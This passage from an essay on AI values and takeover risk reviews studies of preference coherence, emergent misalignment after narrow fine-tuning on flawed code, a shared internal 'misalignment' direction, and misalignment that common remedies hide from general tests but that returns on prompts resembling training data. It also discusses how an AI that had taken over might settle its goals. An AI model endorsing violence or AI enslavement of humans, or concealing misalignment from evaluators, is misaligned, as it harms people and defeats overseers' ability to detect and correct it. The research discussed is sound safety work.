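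Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether making an outcome better makes a model more likely to choose it. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves. The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of comparisons with reasoning turned off and 59% with it turned on. A smaller version did better both times, so coherence did not simply increase with size.

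*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models wrote essays and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The models' rankings of outcomes were consistent enough to predict 94% of their other choices. Yet judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to do their best, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could improve their work, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to.

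A ranking that affects effort so little may be a poor guide to what a model would do with a galaxy. The ranking does show that models have learned a great deal about what humans value, but that is a much weaker finding than showing that they share human values.

### Whether values can go missing one at a time

Experiments on training suggest that an AI's values may change together, whereas the fragility argument is usually made about an AI that loses one value and keeps the others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original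 model gave no such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. Other training data can produce similar results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty roughly halved that share.

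This may be partly because these models represent many kinds of bad behavior in a similar way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers found a single pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment. Adding it to a well-behaved model caused up to half of the model's answers to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model restored good behavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a later paper by the same group, which argues that models learn to misbehave broadly because this is easier to learn than misbehaving in only one area.

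If values are linked in this way, the product-of-factors model overstates some risks and understates others. Its factors vary independently, so an AI with several human values will often lack at least one. Linked values would tend to be kept or lost together, so fewer successors would lack just one value or keep only one or two. But a mistake in training could turn many values bad at once, which is closer to what Tomasik fears than to the loss of boredom.

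These links are weak, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but varied from question to question. *Knowingly Wrong* cites evidence that common remedies can hide the misalignment from general tests, although it returns when a prompt resembles the original training data. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that praises slavery in one answer and gives sensible advice in the next doesn't yet have the settled aims of an AI that has taken over a civilization.

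### From present preferences to settled goals

An AI that had taken over would have time to examine its motives and resolve the conflicts between them. Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects early AIs to have many conflicting drives, and expects their final behavior to depend on the details of how those conflicts are resolved. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but goals don't get corrected in the same way. Two AIs with almost identical preferences today might therefore want very different things after a century of reflection. Carlsmith replies that the same could happen to two people with similar preferences.

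The finding that reasoning makes models more coherent is weak evidence of what reflection might do. But an AI can become coherent by settling on almost any set of priorities, and greater coherence could make a skewed set more dangerous. A model that trades lives at different rates in a news article and a school essay has no single rate to optimize for, but if it settled on one, it would apply that rate everywhere.

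These experiments also involve only AIs trained on human writing. If other civilizations build AIs in a similar way, their AIs will probably absorb some of their creators' values, which humans may or may not share.
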